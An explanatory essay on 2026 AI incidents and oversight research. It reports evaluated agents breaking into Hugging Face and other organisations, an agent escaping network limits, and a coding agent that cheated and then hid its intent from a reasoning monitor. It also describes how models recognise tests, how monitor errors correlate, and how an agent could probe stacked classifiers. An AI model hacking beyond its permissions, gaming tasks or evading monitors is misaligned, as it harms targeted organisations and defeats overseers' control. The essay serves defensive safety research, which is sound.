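In 2026, some of the most serious incidents happened during tests. From 11 to 13 July, agents that OpenAI was evaluating for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI determined only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The research organisation METR later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another.

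It is unlikely that 700 independent agents would have joined the same attack. These agents ran in the same evaluation and could communicate, so one failure of isolation affected hundreds of them. An activity monitor that worked as intended should also have alerted OpenAI before the victim announced the attack.

OpenAI responded by tightening isolation, network access and permissions across its research systems and pausing its largest planned training run of this kind, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). Engineers can test most of these controls separately. About a month later, on 20 September, an agent in a training run got past network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. As with Waymo's school-bus repair, fixing the known problem left other ways for the same kind of failure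 to happen.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed a similar problem in which its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. The two companies' experience suggests that a test environment is itself a safety component and needs testing before an agent runs in it.

Such a test takes less time than test driving. Suppose a company sets up 500 test environments separately and gets each one right 99% of the time. The chance that all 500 are right is less than 1%. A script that tries to reach the outside world from each environment could find most of the faulty ones in minutes. It would miss any route its programmers hadn't thought of, but it would catch ordinary configuration mistakes, which even an unsophisticated agent could exploit.

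### Safety cases that start before release

Researchers have begun to discuss how to write safety cases for the most advanced AI models. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) treats these as arguments about deployment. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing, so an argument about public release would have come too late. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) also covers some internal use of its models, where the risk is that a model will evade the company's oversight.

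A safety case for a training run could combine three claims: that training has made the model unlikely to attempt harm, that containment would stop an attempt, and that monitoring would detect one in time. Engineers can test containment without the model. They can test a monitor on recordings and planted examples, but the result may not hold after further training.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Promotion of Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI used one language model to monitor another that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. A monitor that could read the agent's written reasoning caught 95% of the cheating, compared with 60% for one that could see only its actions. The researchers then penalised the agent in training whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, the agent still cheated but stopped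 writing about it, so the monitor's earlier score no longer applied.

The claim about the model's own behaviour is the hardest to test separately, because alignment training, which is meant to make a model pursue what its developers intend, changes the same network that performs the task. Engineers can only observe how the finished model behaves, and it may behave differently when it recognises a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model would rank them correctly about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Models can therefore often recognise tests, but this result does not show that they behave worse when they believe they are unobserved.

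### When one model checks another

Many monitors are language models, so the similarity of their errors matters. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company tended to make more similar mistakes, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

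Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this. Its measure takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement expected from the models' accuracy, and divides the result by its maximum possible value. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes are becoming more similar as the models improve, and that a model used as a judge gives higher scores to models that resemble it.

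If an agent and a monitor each misjudge 10% of cases and their errors are independent, the monitor catches 90% of the agent's mistakes. If their errors instead have a correlation of 0.5, it catches only 45%. An engineer who tested the monitor on a general set of examples would still measure 90% accuracy.

The published figures don't give the correlation for real monitors. Kim and colleagues' 60% applies only to questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often a monitor would miss an agent's mistake. Both papers also relied heavily on exam-style questions, but a monitor has to recognise a dangerous command, which may be easier than choosing a safe one. Testers would instead have to collect an agent's actual mistakes and count how many the monitor misses. Access permissions are useful here because they don't rely on a language model's judgement.

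### An agent that looks for the weakest part

All these calculations treat failures as accidents, such as fog obscuring a camera's view. But a capable agent pursuing a forbidden goal might deliberately search for the weakest control. Failure rates measured on ordinary inputs would then be far too low.

Suppose a classifier misses one harmful request in 1,000. An attacker who tries 2,000 unrelated versions of a request has an 86% chance of getting at least one through. Adding a second classifier with the same miss rate should reduce the chance that an attempt gets past both to one in a million, if the two fail independently. But if the attacker can find out which classifier blocked each attempt, and can keep the wording that got past the first while changing the rest, getting past both may take a few thousand attempts instead of a million.

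There is good evidence that this happens with human attackers and automated search. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences for language models. Most of the papers introducing these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. When the researchers designed attacks for each defence, the attacks got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

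Limiting the number of attempts helps a great deal, because an attacker can't try 2,000 versions of a request if the first blocked one ends the session and alerts a person. But an agent that can predict which attempt will succeed may need only one. It could behave perfectly until then, so we could learn little about that attempt from its clean record.

Testers can respond by including an attacker in the test of each part. *AI Control* (Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues, 2023) did this for a whole set of protections. The researchers had GPT-4, a strong model at the time, write programs, and treated it as if it might be trying to hide harmful code in them. A weaker model that they trusted checked the programs, and people could inspect only a few. One team designed the protections, and a second team that knew the design instructed GPT-4 in how to defeat them. The researchers found protections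 that kept most of GPT-4's usefulness and made hidden attacks much less likely to succeed than simpler precautions did.

This kind of test doesn't assume that the model is well behaved, and engineers can repeat it when they change a monitor. But its result depends on the attacking team. A future agent that is better at finding weaknesses than the people and models who tested the protections may get past protections that held during the test.
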